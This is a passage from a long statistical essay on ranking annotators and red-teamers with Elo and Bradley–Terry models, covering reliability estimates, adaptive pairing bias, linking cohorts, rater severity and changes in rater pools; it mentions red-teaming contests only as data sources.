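*SD* is the standard deviation of the estimated strengths, and *MSE* is the average of their squared standard errors. Subtracting *MSE* from *SD*² estimates the variance due to lasting differences in strength, so researchers can estimate reliability without a second round of judging. In the portfolio trial, the standard deviation was almost 3 logits (a logit is a unit of log-odds, worth about 174 Elo points) and the typical error was about 0.67 logits, which gives a reliability of (9 − 0.45)/9, or 0.95.

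The software's developer later had two teams of judges rank the same set of International Baccalaureate essays. Separation reliability was 0.95, so the two rankings should have correlated at about 0.95, but according to Kimbell the correlation was 0.64. Two earlier studies of mathematics work found much closer agreement, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 and separation reliability of about 0.9.

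In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) reported simulations in which adaptive pairing produced separation reliability above 0.8 from random data, whose true reliability is zero.

Suppose judges toss a coin for every verdict, and one essay wins 14 of its 20 comparisons by luck. If its opponents are chosen at random, their strengths average out to zero, and its Bradley–Terry estimate is ln(14/6), or 0.85 logits. Under adaptive pairing, most of its opponents are other lucky essays. If their estimated strengths average 0.8, its estimate rises to about 1.65, even though it has won no more often. The estimates for unlucky essays fall in the same way. Comparisons between lucky and unlucky essays would reveal the mistake, but the software avoids them because the estimates predict one-sided results.

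The standard errors barely change. With 20 coin-toss verdicts per essay and random pairing, the estimates' standard deviation and standard error are both about 0.45 logits, so separation reliability is correctly close to zero. If adaptive pairing raises the standard deviation to 1 logit, the formula gives (1 − 0.2)/1, or 0.80.

Better estimation can reduce the bias. The ordinary Bradley–Terry estimate is infinite for an item that wins every comparison, so software applies an adjustment that pulls estimates inwards. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) tested four such adjustments in simulations of 100 items with 20 comparisons each. All four greatly reduced the bias under random pairing, but only one did so under Swiss pairing, and it was not the one that most education researchers seem to use. The formulas suggest that this is because the common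 adjustment weakens as an item's win rate approaches one half, and Swiss pairing pushes all win rates towards one half. The successful adjustment depends on the item's estimated chance of beating each of the other items, including those it was never compared with, so it stays strong for extreme estimates. The paper also proposes a correction based on bootstrapping (refitting the model to many artificial datasets), which removed most of the bias in its simulations.

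The developers chose to make the pairs less even, recommending a gap of at least 1.5 logits between the two items and at least 15 rounds of judging. Bramley told Kimbell that he found this sensible. At that gap, the higher-rated item wins 82% of the time and each comparison gives 60% of the maximum information, so much of the gain in efficiency disappears. Bramley also asked whether adaptive pairing is worth the trouble. For ranking people it probably isn't, since a few extra comparisons do less harm than paying or dismissing someone on the basis of an inflated score. Any annotation or red-teaming contest that matches people with similar ratings, as online chess does, could have the same problem.

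Separation reliability is open to doubt even without adaptive pairing. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons. They repeatedly split the judges into two random groups, fitted a ranking to each group's verdicts and correlated the two rankings. The median correlation was 0.79, compared with a median separation reliability of 0.91. Each group had only half the data, and the standard correction for this (Spearman–Brown), 2*r*/(1 + *r*), raises 0.79 to 0.88. But in one study with nine novice judges and no adaptive pairing, separation reliability was 0.76 while the correlation between the groups was 0.26, or 0.41 after correction. The judges seem to have disagreed in ways that a single ranking fitted to all their verdicts did not show.

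### From ranked annotations to ranked annotators

In the portfolio trial, each pupil submitted one portfolio, so even a true reliability of 0.95 would only mean that judges could order the portfolios consistently. It would not show that the same pupils would come top with a different assignment. Researchers usually assume that the quality of a student's work represents the student's competence, as Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022) point out in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*.

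The Elo tournaments of Berijanian and colleagues have better data for ranking people, because all seven researchers annotated the same twenty passages. Each researcher competed against each of the other six once per passage, for a total of 120 such contests per person.

To rank the seven annotators, an evaluator could give each person one strength for all the passages and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the 420 contests between them. Everyone met everyone else equally often, so a plain win rate would give the same order. Estimating the margin of error takes more care. A person's six contests on a passage all involve the same annotation, so one careless annotation can lose all six. A suitable model divides the strength of each annotation into two parts:

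$$\text{strength of person } i \text{ on passage } t = u_i + e_{it}$$

Here *u* is the person's general skill, and *e* is how much better or worse than usual they did on that passage. Judging the same annotations more times measures their quality more precisely, but finding out whether a person is usually good requires their annotations on more passages.

Suppose *u* has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits and *e* has a standard deviation of 0.8. Each person has 120 evenly matched contests, which the evaluator can spread over few passages or many:

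| Passages | Contests per passage | Reliability of the ranking of people |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.79 |
| 120 | 1 | 0.87 |

A calculation that ignores *e* gives 0.88 in every row. The last row makes the best use of the judges' time, but the annotators have to annotate six times as many passages as in the second row.

The seven researchers also judged one another's work. That was reasonable in a study of similarity measures, but people competing for pay could recognise a rival's style and mark the work down, so outside judges would be safer.

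Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the same approach on a larger scale in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a study of AI image scoring. They had 15 experts make 45,900 comparisons of 150 Chinese paintings, calculated Elo scores from the comparisons, and had the same experts mark the paintings from 1 to 5. Five experts judged each of three categories. On average, an expert's own ranking put 79% of pairs in the same order as the group's ranking when the experts compared paintings, but only 69% when they gave marks. This fits Pollitt's argument about severity, although some of the gap may come from ties, since there were only five possible marks for 50 paintings.

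These figures are a start towards ranking the experts, but they overstate each expert's agreement with the group, because the expert's own verdicts make up a fifth of those behind the group's ranking. Experts in different categories never judged the same paintings, so an evaluator could compare an expert only with the other four in their group.

### How many contests a ranking needs

The evidence needed depends on how much people really differ. If someone has *n* contests and a chance *p* of winning each one, the standard error of their strength in logits is approximately

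$$SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

Forty contests at even odds give 1/√10, or 0.32 logits, which is 55 Elo points. Suppose true skill in the pool has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, so that someone one standard deviation above average beats an average person 62% of the time. Reliability is then 0.25/(0.25 + 0.10), or 0.71. The table shows how it changes with the number of contests and the spread of skill:

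| Contests each | Standard error (Elo points) | Reliability, spread 0.25 logits | Spread 0.5 | Spread 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 55 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 160 | 27 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 640 | 14 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

If people differ half as much, each needs four times as many contests for the same reliability. A company that admits only annotators who pass a difficult test will therefore find them harder to rank.

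For this reason, advice from education does not apply directly. Kinnear and colleagues recommend ten comparisons per item, so each item appears in about 20. That is usually enough for essays, whose estimated strengths typically have a standard deviation between 1.5 and 3.5 logits. With a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, 20 comparisons per item between evenly matched items give a reliability of only 0.56. Extra comparisons also help less when judges have different tastes. Three studies in which ordinary people compared coffee, ice cream or pizza had separation reliability below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per item.

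Crompvoets and colleagues recommend at least 41 comparisons per item for a trustworthy estimate of separation reliability. They also advise using separation reliability only when the true variance is at least 1. A standard deviation of 0.5 logits is a variance of 0.25, so an evaluator with a pool of similar people should check the ranking by splitting the data.

The table makes the usual Bradley–Terry assumptions (constant skill, independent results and no ties) and also assumes no variation from task to task. It treats the opponents' strengths as known, which matters little in a well-mixed schedule. But a person's rating is much more uncertain if they have faced only a few opponents who have barely competed against anyone else.

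Even odds are the least realistic assumption for red-teaming. In the Gray Swan contest with 464 participants, the success rate was 3.2%. At that rate, a red-teamer needs about 320 chats to provide as much information as 40 even contests. At the 0.5% rate against Claude Opus 4.5, they need about 2,000 chats.

Large pools also need a schedule that limits the number of comparisons. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues used Elo to classify items from random comparisons in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023). They found that the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to *N* log *N*, where *N* is the number of items. Going from 100 items to 1,000 would therefore take about 15 times as many comparisons, while comparing every pair would take about 100 times as many. However, sorting items into classes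 such as toxic and harmless is easier than ranking people, and people near the cut-off for a bonus may need many more comparisons than the rest.

### Telling two annotators apart

Suppose one annotator is right 80% of the time and another 75%, on pairs with known answers. If each casts *n* votes, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.75 \times 0.25}{n}}$$

Each annotator needs about 550 votes for the gap of five percentage points to equal two standard errors. Even then, the observed gap will fall short of two standard errors about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink it as to widen it. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 1,100 votes from each annotator.

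This assumes that the annotators judge different, randomly chosen pairs. If they judge the same pairs, both tend to get the hard ones wrong, so less of the gap between them is due to luck. If their results have a correlation of 0.3, 390 votes each on the same pairs give as much evidence as 550 each on different pairs.

Few annotators in the studies of BBQ and Crowd-BT cast close to that many votes. The experts who judged the paintings did, with 612 comparisons on each aspect of quality, but their verdicts were not independent because they compared the same 50 paintings repeatedly.

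Weaker evidence may be enough for smaller decisions. With 100 votes each, the better annotator will rank higher nearly four times in five. A ranking that reliable might be good enough for deciding who gets the next batch of work, but it is a poor reason to dismiss someone.

### Ranges of places

A leaderboard can show this uncertainty by giving each person a range of places. The best place in the range is one more than the number of people clearly ahead of them, and the worst is the size of the group minus the number clearly behind them. A gap can count as clear if it is more than two standard errors of the difference. That threshold is about 78 points if everyone has 160 evenly matched contests and 155 points if everyone has 40.

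| Red-teamer | Rating | Places with 160 contests each | Places with 40 contests each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1620 | 1–2 | 1–4 |
| B | 1570 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| C | 1530 | 2–4 | 1–5 |
| D | 1500 | 2–4 | 1–5 |
| E | 1400 | 5 | 3–5 |

With 40 contests each, any of four of the five people could be the best, so a large prize for first place would be hard to justify. With 160 contests each, the organiser can at least be fairly confident about who is last.

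Even these ranges are slightly too narrow, because five people form ten pairs, and any of those pairs could show a seemingly clear gap by chance. Raising the threshold to 2.8 standard errors keeps the risk of any false gap below 5%. When each person has 160 contests, the higher threshold widens A's range to 1–3.

### Resampling people instead of votes

Bootstrapping can produce these ranges without a formula for the standard error. The evaluator draws a new dataset at random from the real one, allowing repeats, then refits the ranking and records each person's place. After thousands of repetitions, a person's range is the middle 95% of their places. The ranges depend heavily on whether the evaluator draws individual votes or draws judges and keeps all of each judge's votes together.

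Suppose five judges each make 100 comparisons between the work of two annotators, Ida and Jon. Three judges prefer Ida's work 70% of the time, and the other two prefer Jon's 70% of the time. Ida wins 270 of the 500 comparisons, or 54%.

| What the evaluator resamples | How often Jon comes out ahead |
|---|---|
| Votes | About 4% |
| Judges | About 32% |

Resampling votes shows what might happen if the same five judges did the job again, while resampling judges shows what might happen with a different panel. Resampling judges is usually more useful because the judges stand in for a larger group of experts or users. Five judges are too few to estimate the 32% precisely, but it is a much better warning than the 4%. Verhavert and colleagues, like Kinnear and colleagues, split their data by judge when they measured reliability, which also tests for disagreement between judges.

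Raters often disagree when they compare the same work. When the seven researchers in a study by Berijanian and colleagues compared the same pairs of model-written annotations, they all agreed on only half the pairs, though they were 90% consistent with themselves.

An evaluator who scores raters by how well they fit a shared ranking needs to resample people slightly differently. BBQ's bootstrap redrew the whole pool of raters, which was fine for testing the ranking of items, but a rater who is missing from a draw gets no score. To estimate the uncertainty in one rater's score, the evaluator can keep that rater in every draw and redraw the other raters and the tasks that rater judged.

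### Why the leader's score is too high

Every rating reflects both skill and luck. Luck averages out over the group, but not for the person at the top, because good luck helps people get there. If 20 equally skilled people each have 40 even contests, the leader will on average appear about 100 Elo points better than the rest.

When people do differ, part of the leader's advantage is real. The next table assumes 20 people whose skills have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, or 87 Elo points:

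| Contests each | Leader's average rating above the group mean | Skill | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 192 points | 137 | 55 |
| 160 | 170 points | 155 | 15 |

The most skilled person in such a group is on average about 162 points above the mean. The person ranked first after 40 contests is on average 25 points less skilled than that, because the most skilled person often doesn't rank first.

Adaptive pairing makes the exaggeration worse because it stretches the whole scale. Shrinkage corrects the leader's score on average, and it leaves the order unchanged if everyone has the same number of contests. An organiser can also give the top few people new contests and rate them only on those, since including the old results would bring back some of the luck.

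This month's top scorers will tend to score lower next month, and the low scorers higher, even if nobody's work has changed. Managers can easily misread this as evidence that a bonus made the top scorers complacent or that a warning helped the low scorers improve. To find out whether its warnings work, a company could send them to a randomly chosen half of the low scorers and compare the two halves a month later.

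## What happens to ratings when the pool of people changes

A rating compares a person with everyone else in the calculation, so it can change even if the person works exactly as before. In the earlier example of 60 raters who rank the answers one way and 40 who rank them the opposite way, BBQ gives low scores to the 40. If 21 of the 60 leave, the 40 become the majority and get the high scores, even though all the remaining raters rank the answers as they did before.

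### Two groups with nothing in common

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding the same number *c* to both leaves that difference alone:

$$(R_B + c) - (R_A + c) = R_B - R_A$$

Every predicted probability therefore stays the same. Multiplying every Bradley–Terry strength by the same number also leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Butler and Whelan (2000) explain in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*.

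This is harmless in a single well-mixed pool, but it makes separate pools impossible to compare. If two groups of red-teamers share no targets, an evaluator can add 300 points to everyone in one group and to all their targets, and the ratings will fit the results just as well, so the results cannot show whether the groups are equally good or 300 points apart. Butler and Whelan call the predicted probability between two such groups "arbitrary", since any value from 0 to 1 fits.

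A similar problem arises when two groups of annotators judge separate sets of answers. In Xie and colleagues' precision model, doubling all the differences between one group's answers and halving that group's precision doesn't change any prediction. The two groups' precision scores are therefore comparable only if the groups share some answers or some annotators.

Many rating programs add a weak prior that pulls every rating towards the same value. This can hide the fact that no comparisons link two groups, because the program still prints a single list. The prior places the groups at about the same average level, so the program assumes how they compare instead of measuring it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated 2,000 contests between seven language models of known strength and fitted the results with Chatbot Arena's own code. The order was right when all the models could meet, but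 four of the seven came out in the wrong places when the schedule kept many of them apart.

### One frozen model as a link

Suppose Priya and Sam attack a model in spring, and Omar and Lena attack its successor in autumn. The organiser gives each model a rating of 1500. Priya ranks first and Lena last, but that may be because the successor is harder to break. To check, the organiser keeps the old model unchanged and asks Omar and Lena to attack it too.

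| Red-teamer | Success against old model | Success against new model | Rating without the link | Rating with the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya (spring) | 64% | None | 1600 | 1600 |
| Sam (spring) | 50% | None | 1500 | 1500 |
| Omar (autumn) | 76% | 50% | 1500 | 1700 |
| Lena (autumn) | 64% | 36% | 1400 | 1600 |

Omar is 200 points above the old model and level with the new one, so the new model has a rating of 1700. Everyone in the autumn cohort moves up by 200 points. Omar now leads, and Lena is tied with Priya.

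Any error in the link shifts every rating in the cohort by the same amount, so it doesn't change the order within the cohort. If the autumn cohort makes 100 attacks on the frozen model and about 70% succeed, the standard error of the link is roughly 38 rating points. Recruiting more people doesn't reduce it unless they attack the frozen model too.

The old model must also stay equally hard to break. Its weights, instructions, filters and judge must stay the same, and even then the autumn cohort may have read about attacks discovered over the summer. A second frozen model, kept out of public view, would help detect this. If the autumn cohort comes out 200 points ahead on one frozen model and only 50 ahead on the other, the organiser should not trust either figure. People who take part in both rounds can also link the two sets of ratings, but only if their skill has stayed the same.

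Red-teaming programmes change a lot between rounds. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic asked participants to find a single strategy that would get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions, mostly about chemical and biological weapons. A later round, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), had eight questions and a different system. If one red-teamer got five questions answered in the first round and another got five answered in the later one, their counts alone are not enough to rank them.

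### Entrants and leavers

*Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) notes that the total rating in an Elo pool stays constant if all players have the same K-factor and nobody joins or leaves. Suppose 20 red-teamers who compete against each other all start at 1500, for a total of 30,000 points. After a few months, the five weakest leave with 1400 each. The remaining 15 have 23,000 points, an average of 1533. If five newcomers join at 1500, the average for all 20 is 1525, and it will rise again if the next people to leave are also weak.

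Conversely, the average rating falls when the best people leave. Gray Swan hires contractors from its contests, and if it hired five people rated 1600 from this pool, the average of those remaining would be 1467. *The self-justifying Elo rating system* (2018) describes both effects and suggests leaving inactive players out of the calculation or giving old results less weight.

If a Bradley–Terry fit holds the average rating at 1500 and the five people at 1400 drop out, everyone else's rating falls by 33 points to restore the average. The gaps between the people who stay don't change. But if a company pays a bonus to anyone rated above 1600, the bonus becomes easier or harder to earn depending on who left.

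When people play against models, new models also change people's ratings. Suppose a model enters at 1500 but is really 200 points stronger than the 20 red-teamers who attack it, all rated 1500. By the time its rating settles, it has gained about 190 points from them, so each has lost just under 10 without becoming any worse.

Choosing a better starting rating for newcomers can help. TopCoder, a programming contest, used to start everyone at 1200. *An Elo-based rating system for TopCoder SRM* (2019) raises the starting rating each year, because existing players improve and newcomers can practise on old rounds. Red-teamers can similarly study old attacks, so this year's beginners may be better than last year's.

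Small errors in such adjustments can build up, as they did in a model for rating soccer clubs. *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (Shelopugin and Sirotkin, 2026) covers clubs from 252 leagues. Fewer than 3% of the matches were international, and only those provide evidence of how strong one country is relative to another. In some leagues, an earlier version of the model gave promoted clubs more rating points than it took from relegated ones. The surplus was small each season, but over 25 seasons it left those leagues' clubs overrated in international competition.

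Shelopugin and Sirotkin now give promoted clubs the same number of points that relegated clubs lose, but they do not keep the total exactly constant. A club with no recent history starts 90 points above the average rating of the clubs that just left, because clubs tend to leave after an unusually bad spell. When they took those 90 points back from the other clubs, predictions got worse. Regular links to other leagues matter more than a constant total. Their published list omits six leagues that had no links for three seasons, as well as the Russian leagues, whose clubs have played almost no international matches since 2022. Organisers of red-teaming contests could likewise decline to rank people across rounds that have no link.

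Ratings can also become outdated when the tasks change. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated four models in two phases, with a different main task in each. Retiring one model after the first phase changed the final order of all four, because the retired model's record reflected only the earlier mix of tasks. The same problem arises when a red-teamer leaves a contest before it switches from chatbots to AI agents.

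### Perfect records

A red-teamer who wins all five of their attacks has no finite Bradley–Terry rating. If their opponents are rated 1500, the probability of the five wins keeps rising with the red-teamer's rating:

| Red-teamer's rating | Probability of winning all five |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 62% |
| 2300 | 95% |
| 2700 | 99.5% |

An undefeated contestant has no best-fitting rating, since a higher one always fits slightly better. For someone who loses every contest, a lower one always does. Butler and Whelan cite the general condition for best-fitting ratings to exist, which Ford proved in 1957. However an evaluator divides the contestants into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. Playing everyone is not enough, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out, because an undefeated contestant still gets an infinite score.

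Red-teaming data often fail this condition. At SaTML's 2024 contest, 128 of the 163 teams broke no defence, so a Bradley–Terry fit would push all their ratings towards minus infinity. A frozen model that one cohort never breaks also can't link that cohort's ratings to another's, because the results show only that the model is stronger than the cohort, not by how much.

The usual solution is to add imaginary results or a prior. With one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against a 1500 opponent, the record of five wins becomes 6–1 and the rating is 1811. With half a win and half a loss, the rating is 1917. The 106-point difference comes entirely from the evaluator's choice, so it would be better to list such a person on a leaderboard as unbeaten after five attacks. Elo always gives a finite number because it stops updating after the last result, but that number depends on K and on how many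 contests the person has played.

### Severity, care and taste

New annotators can differ from the old ones in how harsh they are, how carefully they work and what they like. These differences have separate effects on the scores. Suppose a pool gives answer A an average of 7 out of 10 and answer B an average of 6, and 70% of the pool prefers A. The organiser then replaces half of the pool:

| Replacements | Average score for A | Average score for B | Share choosing A |
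|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 | 70% |
| People who score everything two points lower | 6 | 5 | 70% |
| People who score and choose at random | 6.25 | 5.75 | 60% |
| People who mostly prefer B | 6.25 | 6.75 | 45% |

(The people in the last row score A 5.5 and B 7.5 on average, and 20% of them choose A.)

Severity lowers the rubric scores but has no effect on the choices, as Pollitt argued about examiners. If annotator *k* adds a constant γ to every score, negative for a harsh annotator, then the difference between the two answers is

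$$(a + \gamma_k) - (b + \gamma_k) = a - b$$

Careless raters shrink the gap between the answers but don't reverse their order, as long as the careful raters still lean the same way. A model such as BBQ can reduce this effect by giving careless raters' votes less weight, as it did with the unscreened raters. Differences in taste can reverse the order, and correcting for carelessness won't fix that.

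The annotators' own scores change as well. Someone from the original pool who always picks A agrees with 70% of the votes at first, 60% after the careless people arrive, and 45% after the people who prefer B arrive. An employer who required at least 50% agreement would dismiss this person in the last case, even though their work hadn't changed.

An annotator's severity cancels out of a pairwise comparison only if it applies equally to both answers. An annotator who is harsher on long answers will pick the shorter one more often than other annotators do, so in a forced choice this harshness counts as a difference in taste. Severity can also affect the results if the form has a "both are bad" option, because harsh annotators will use it more often.

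### A new reviewer who hid an improvement

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) show how rater severity can affect rubric scores. They studied an AI agent that conducts live job interviews for micro1, a recruitment company. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored recordings of 2,611 interviews in 14 batches. The reviewers scored nine aspects of each interview, such as delays, audio quality and conversation structure, and an index averaged the nine scores.

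Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored roughly half of each batch. A third reviewer scored 47 recordings from a single batch. On interviews from the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. Batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

Zhang and Esposito model each score as the agent's reliability at the time (θ), plus the reviewer's severity (γ), plus noise. If *s* is the share of a batch that each reviewer scored, the raw average changes between two batches by

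$$\Delta \bar y = \Delta\theta + \sum_r \Delta s_r\,\gamma_r + \text{noise}$$

The middle term does not depend on the agent. B scored none of the interviews on 9 May. On 10 August, B scored 112 of 260, or 43%, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34 standard deviations. The agent improved by 0.48 between these dates, but the raw average rose by only 0.13.

Over the whole study, the raw scores rose only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but after adjustment for the reviewers they rose 0.102 a month. Zhang and Esposito then smoothed out the noise between batches and estimated a total rise of 0.53 standard deviations from late March to 10 August. A manager who looked only at the raw averages would have seen almost no improvement from five months of engineering work.

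The adjustment depends on overlap between reviewers. A and B scored interviews from the same batches, which shows how much their severity differs, and A scored interviews in every batch, so the early batches can be compared with the later ones. If B had replaced A on 21 May, the data could not have shown whether the agent had got worse or the new reviewer was stricter. The two cohorts of red-teamers had the same problem until the organiser added the frozen model.

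Within a batch, the choice of reviewer must also be unrelated to how difficult the interviews are. If B had received more of the bad interviews, the model's estimate of B's severity would be too high. Random assignment is the simple way to prevent this.

Each reviewer's severity must stay constant too. The gap between A and B varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across the nine batches they shared, which is more than chance would explain, but it had no clear trend. Zhang and Esposito also analyzed A's scores alone, which need no adjustment for other reviewers, and found a rise of 0.124 a month, so the adjustment probably did not create the improvement. Analyzing A's scores alone would not reveal a gradual change in A's standards, whether or not B's changed in the same way.

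The mix of interviews also changed, which might explain some of the rise. The share for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May, and fewer applicants came through referrals later in the summer. Support tickets about interviews, which do not depend on the reviewers, fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. That supports the direction of the change but not its exact size.

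B was stricter than A on some measures but not on others. B's scores were 1.40 standard deviations lower than A's for delays but only 0.13 lower for conversation structure, and the two agreed about whether the video froze. They differed most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. Yet B was 2.2 percentage points less likely than A to report a critical failure. Adjusting all of B's scores by the same amount would therefore overcorrect some and undercorrect others. The adjustment also can't show which reviewer's standard was right, so it is no reason to rank A above B.

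Pairwise judgements would remove the part of B's severity that applies equally to every interview, but B's greater sensitivity to pauses would still affect B's choice between an interview with long delays and one without.

### Evidence that the make-up of a pool matters

The largest test of demographic differences comes from Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 language models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once, for at least three turns. They then picked the better model or declared a tie.

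Petrova and colleagues fitted one strength for each model, with adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. Only the difference between two models' adjustments affects a choice. If older people liked every model 10% less, it would cancel out, so the adjustments measure taste. On average, a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by this much:

| Grouping | Average difference in rank |
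|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

The model Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. Older people also declared ties more often, 12.5% of the time compared with 9.7% for the youngest group, so the share of decisive votes depends on who is in the pool.

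A difference of three places can be small when models are close together. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, and *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two human votes was enough to swap the top two models on Chatbot Arena. Chance can also make groups look different. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) acknowledges this about its own demographic rankings, which are based on fewer annotations than its overall ranking. In HUMAINE, chance would affect all three groupings, so it probably doesn't explain why the differences by age are about twice as large as the others.

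The age difference is harder to interpret. Participants chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have asked about different things. They might have agreed about which model was better if they had read the same answers. Having everyone judge the same fixed set of conversations would be a fairer test of whether their tastes differ.

Language also affects ratings, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* by Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026). They divided votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) into four groups by prompt language. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the sole winner across all the votes, but it did noticeably worse in some languages. To do as well as possible in the worst group, they had to spread their choice across four models.

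Petrova and colleagues correct for the mix of participants by weighting each group by its share of the population in census data. Suppose 60% of younger annotators prefer answer A, but only 30% of older ones do. In a pool that is 80% young, A wins with 54% of the vote. If the two groups count equally, A loses with 45%, and an annotator who prefers A moves from the majority to the minority.

Weighting works only for characteristics the organiser records, and it assumes older people in the pool have the same tastes as older people elsewhere. The census is also the wrong target for some products, such as a tool for young programmers, which should probably suit them rather than the general population.

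Ratings can also differ with the raters' expertise. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowdworkers with experts and found that the two pools often disagreed about individual items, even though small leaderboards came out similar for both. Similar leaderboards are therefore poor evidence that two pools are interchangeable for scoring annotators, because an annotator's score comes from individual items. A language model used as the reference can also favor one pool. All three models that *Whose Gold?* tested as judges agreed more with the crowd's majority than with the experts', so scoring annotators against such a judge could penalize experts for answers that other experts share.

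### Who gets into the pool

Selection affects who is in a pool before anyone is rated. For Anthropic's red-teaming programme, Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications and invited 405 people. The application form asked about experience of breaking AI systems and included open-ended questions. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, graded the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and the highest scorers got in. Six people joined by other routes.

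Screening is a sensible way to avoid reading 800 applications, but it affects what a later ranking means. The lowest-ranked participant may still be better than most applicants. Screening for ethics also removes some people who resemble real attackers. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their cohort represents only a subset of potential adversaries, so the best red-teamer in it may not be a good guide to what a criminal could do.

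When a model grades applications, its biases affect who is selected. It may favour applicants who describe their skills well in writing over those who have the skills but describe them less well. The published distribution of grades shows that the accepted applicants scored highly, as the process intended, but it cannot show whether the grades predicted successful attacks.

Checking this prediction only on the people admitted would be misleading. If grades correlate at 0.5 with later success among all applicants and the developer admits the top half, the correlation among those admitted will be only about 0.33, because their grades vary less. Admitting people on a combination of grades causes another distortion. Someone with modest skill needs high marks for effort to get in, so skill and effort can be negatively correlated among those admitted even if they are unrelated among all applicants.

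Participation narrows the pool further. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of the 405 people they invited were active, meaning they made at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. This rule could exclude a red-teamer so good that the system rarely blocks them. That was unlikely here, because the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, but with a more permissive system the rule could remove some of the best people from the ranking.

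A developer can test a screening process by admitting a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, without telling the judges who they are. If those people break the system about as often as the applicants who passed, the grades do not measure the skill the developer needs.

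## Changes in raters' standards over time

Rater drift is a change over time in how the same rater, or the pool of raters as a whole, judges unchanged material. It can happen even if nobody joins or leaves the pool. A rater who has read better answers for a year may reject one they would once have accepted, and a rater in their fourth hour of work may stop reading closely. An evaluator who combines judgments from different dates can mistake drift for a change in the answers or a fault in a particular rater.

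### Thresholds, preferences and attention

Drift can move a rater's threshold for what is acceptable, change which of two answers they prefer, or change how closely they read. Suppose a rater compares pairs of answers and may also reject both. When they choose, they pick the answer that the pool ranks higher nine times in ten, and they judge a pair afresh each time they see it. Here is what happens if one thing changes:

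| Change in the rater | Rejects both | Matches the pool's ranking when choosing | Makes the same choice if the pair comes up twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 90% | 82% |
| Higher threshold | 25% | 90% | 82% |
| Opposite preference on a quarter of pairs | 15% | 70% | 82% |
| Guesses half the time | 15% | 70% | 58% |

A higher threshold works like greater severity. It lowers the rater's rubric scores but doesn't change their choices, so their quality parameter stays the same. The rater will also seem less reliable if the evaluator counts a rejection as disagreement whenever most raters in the pool picked an answer.

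The new preference and the guessing reduce the rater's agreement with the shared ranking equally. If every pair had a 90% favourite, BBQ without its prior would estimate a quality of 0.5 in both cases. Showing the rater the same pairs twice distinguishes the two, because people with an unusual taste repeat their choices more consistently than people who guess.

Paying more attention can look like a higher threshold, since a rater who reads more closely finds more to reject.

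### Harsher votes on unchanged AI models

Voters on Chatbot Arena can pick either answer, call a tie, or click "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used these votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* to test whether people became harder to please between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only votes on pairs of frozen models, which are either dated versions that companies publish as fixed or models with fixed, downloadable weights. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs.

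Their model of a vote has a threshold *T* and two perceived qualities, *v*:

$$\text{the voter clicks "both are bad" if } \max(v_a, v_b) < T$$

A voter with a threshold of 5 who sees answers worth 5.5 and 4 picks the 5.5 answer. If the threshold rises to 6, the same voter rejects both, while still thinking the 5.5 answer is better. Rejections of the same two models can also rise because voters notice more flaws or because the answers get worse. The researchers call voters pickier if they have a higher threshold or read more closely, because a higher threshold and closer reading can't be distinguished from the votes.

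To measure the change, they fitted

$$\text{share rejecting both} = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + \beta \times \text{months since May 2023}$$

Each pair has its own α, which absorbs how good its two models are. β therefore measures only how votes on the same pair changed. They repeated the calculation for the other possible votes:

| Vote | Average share | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
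|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
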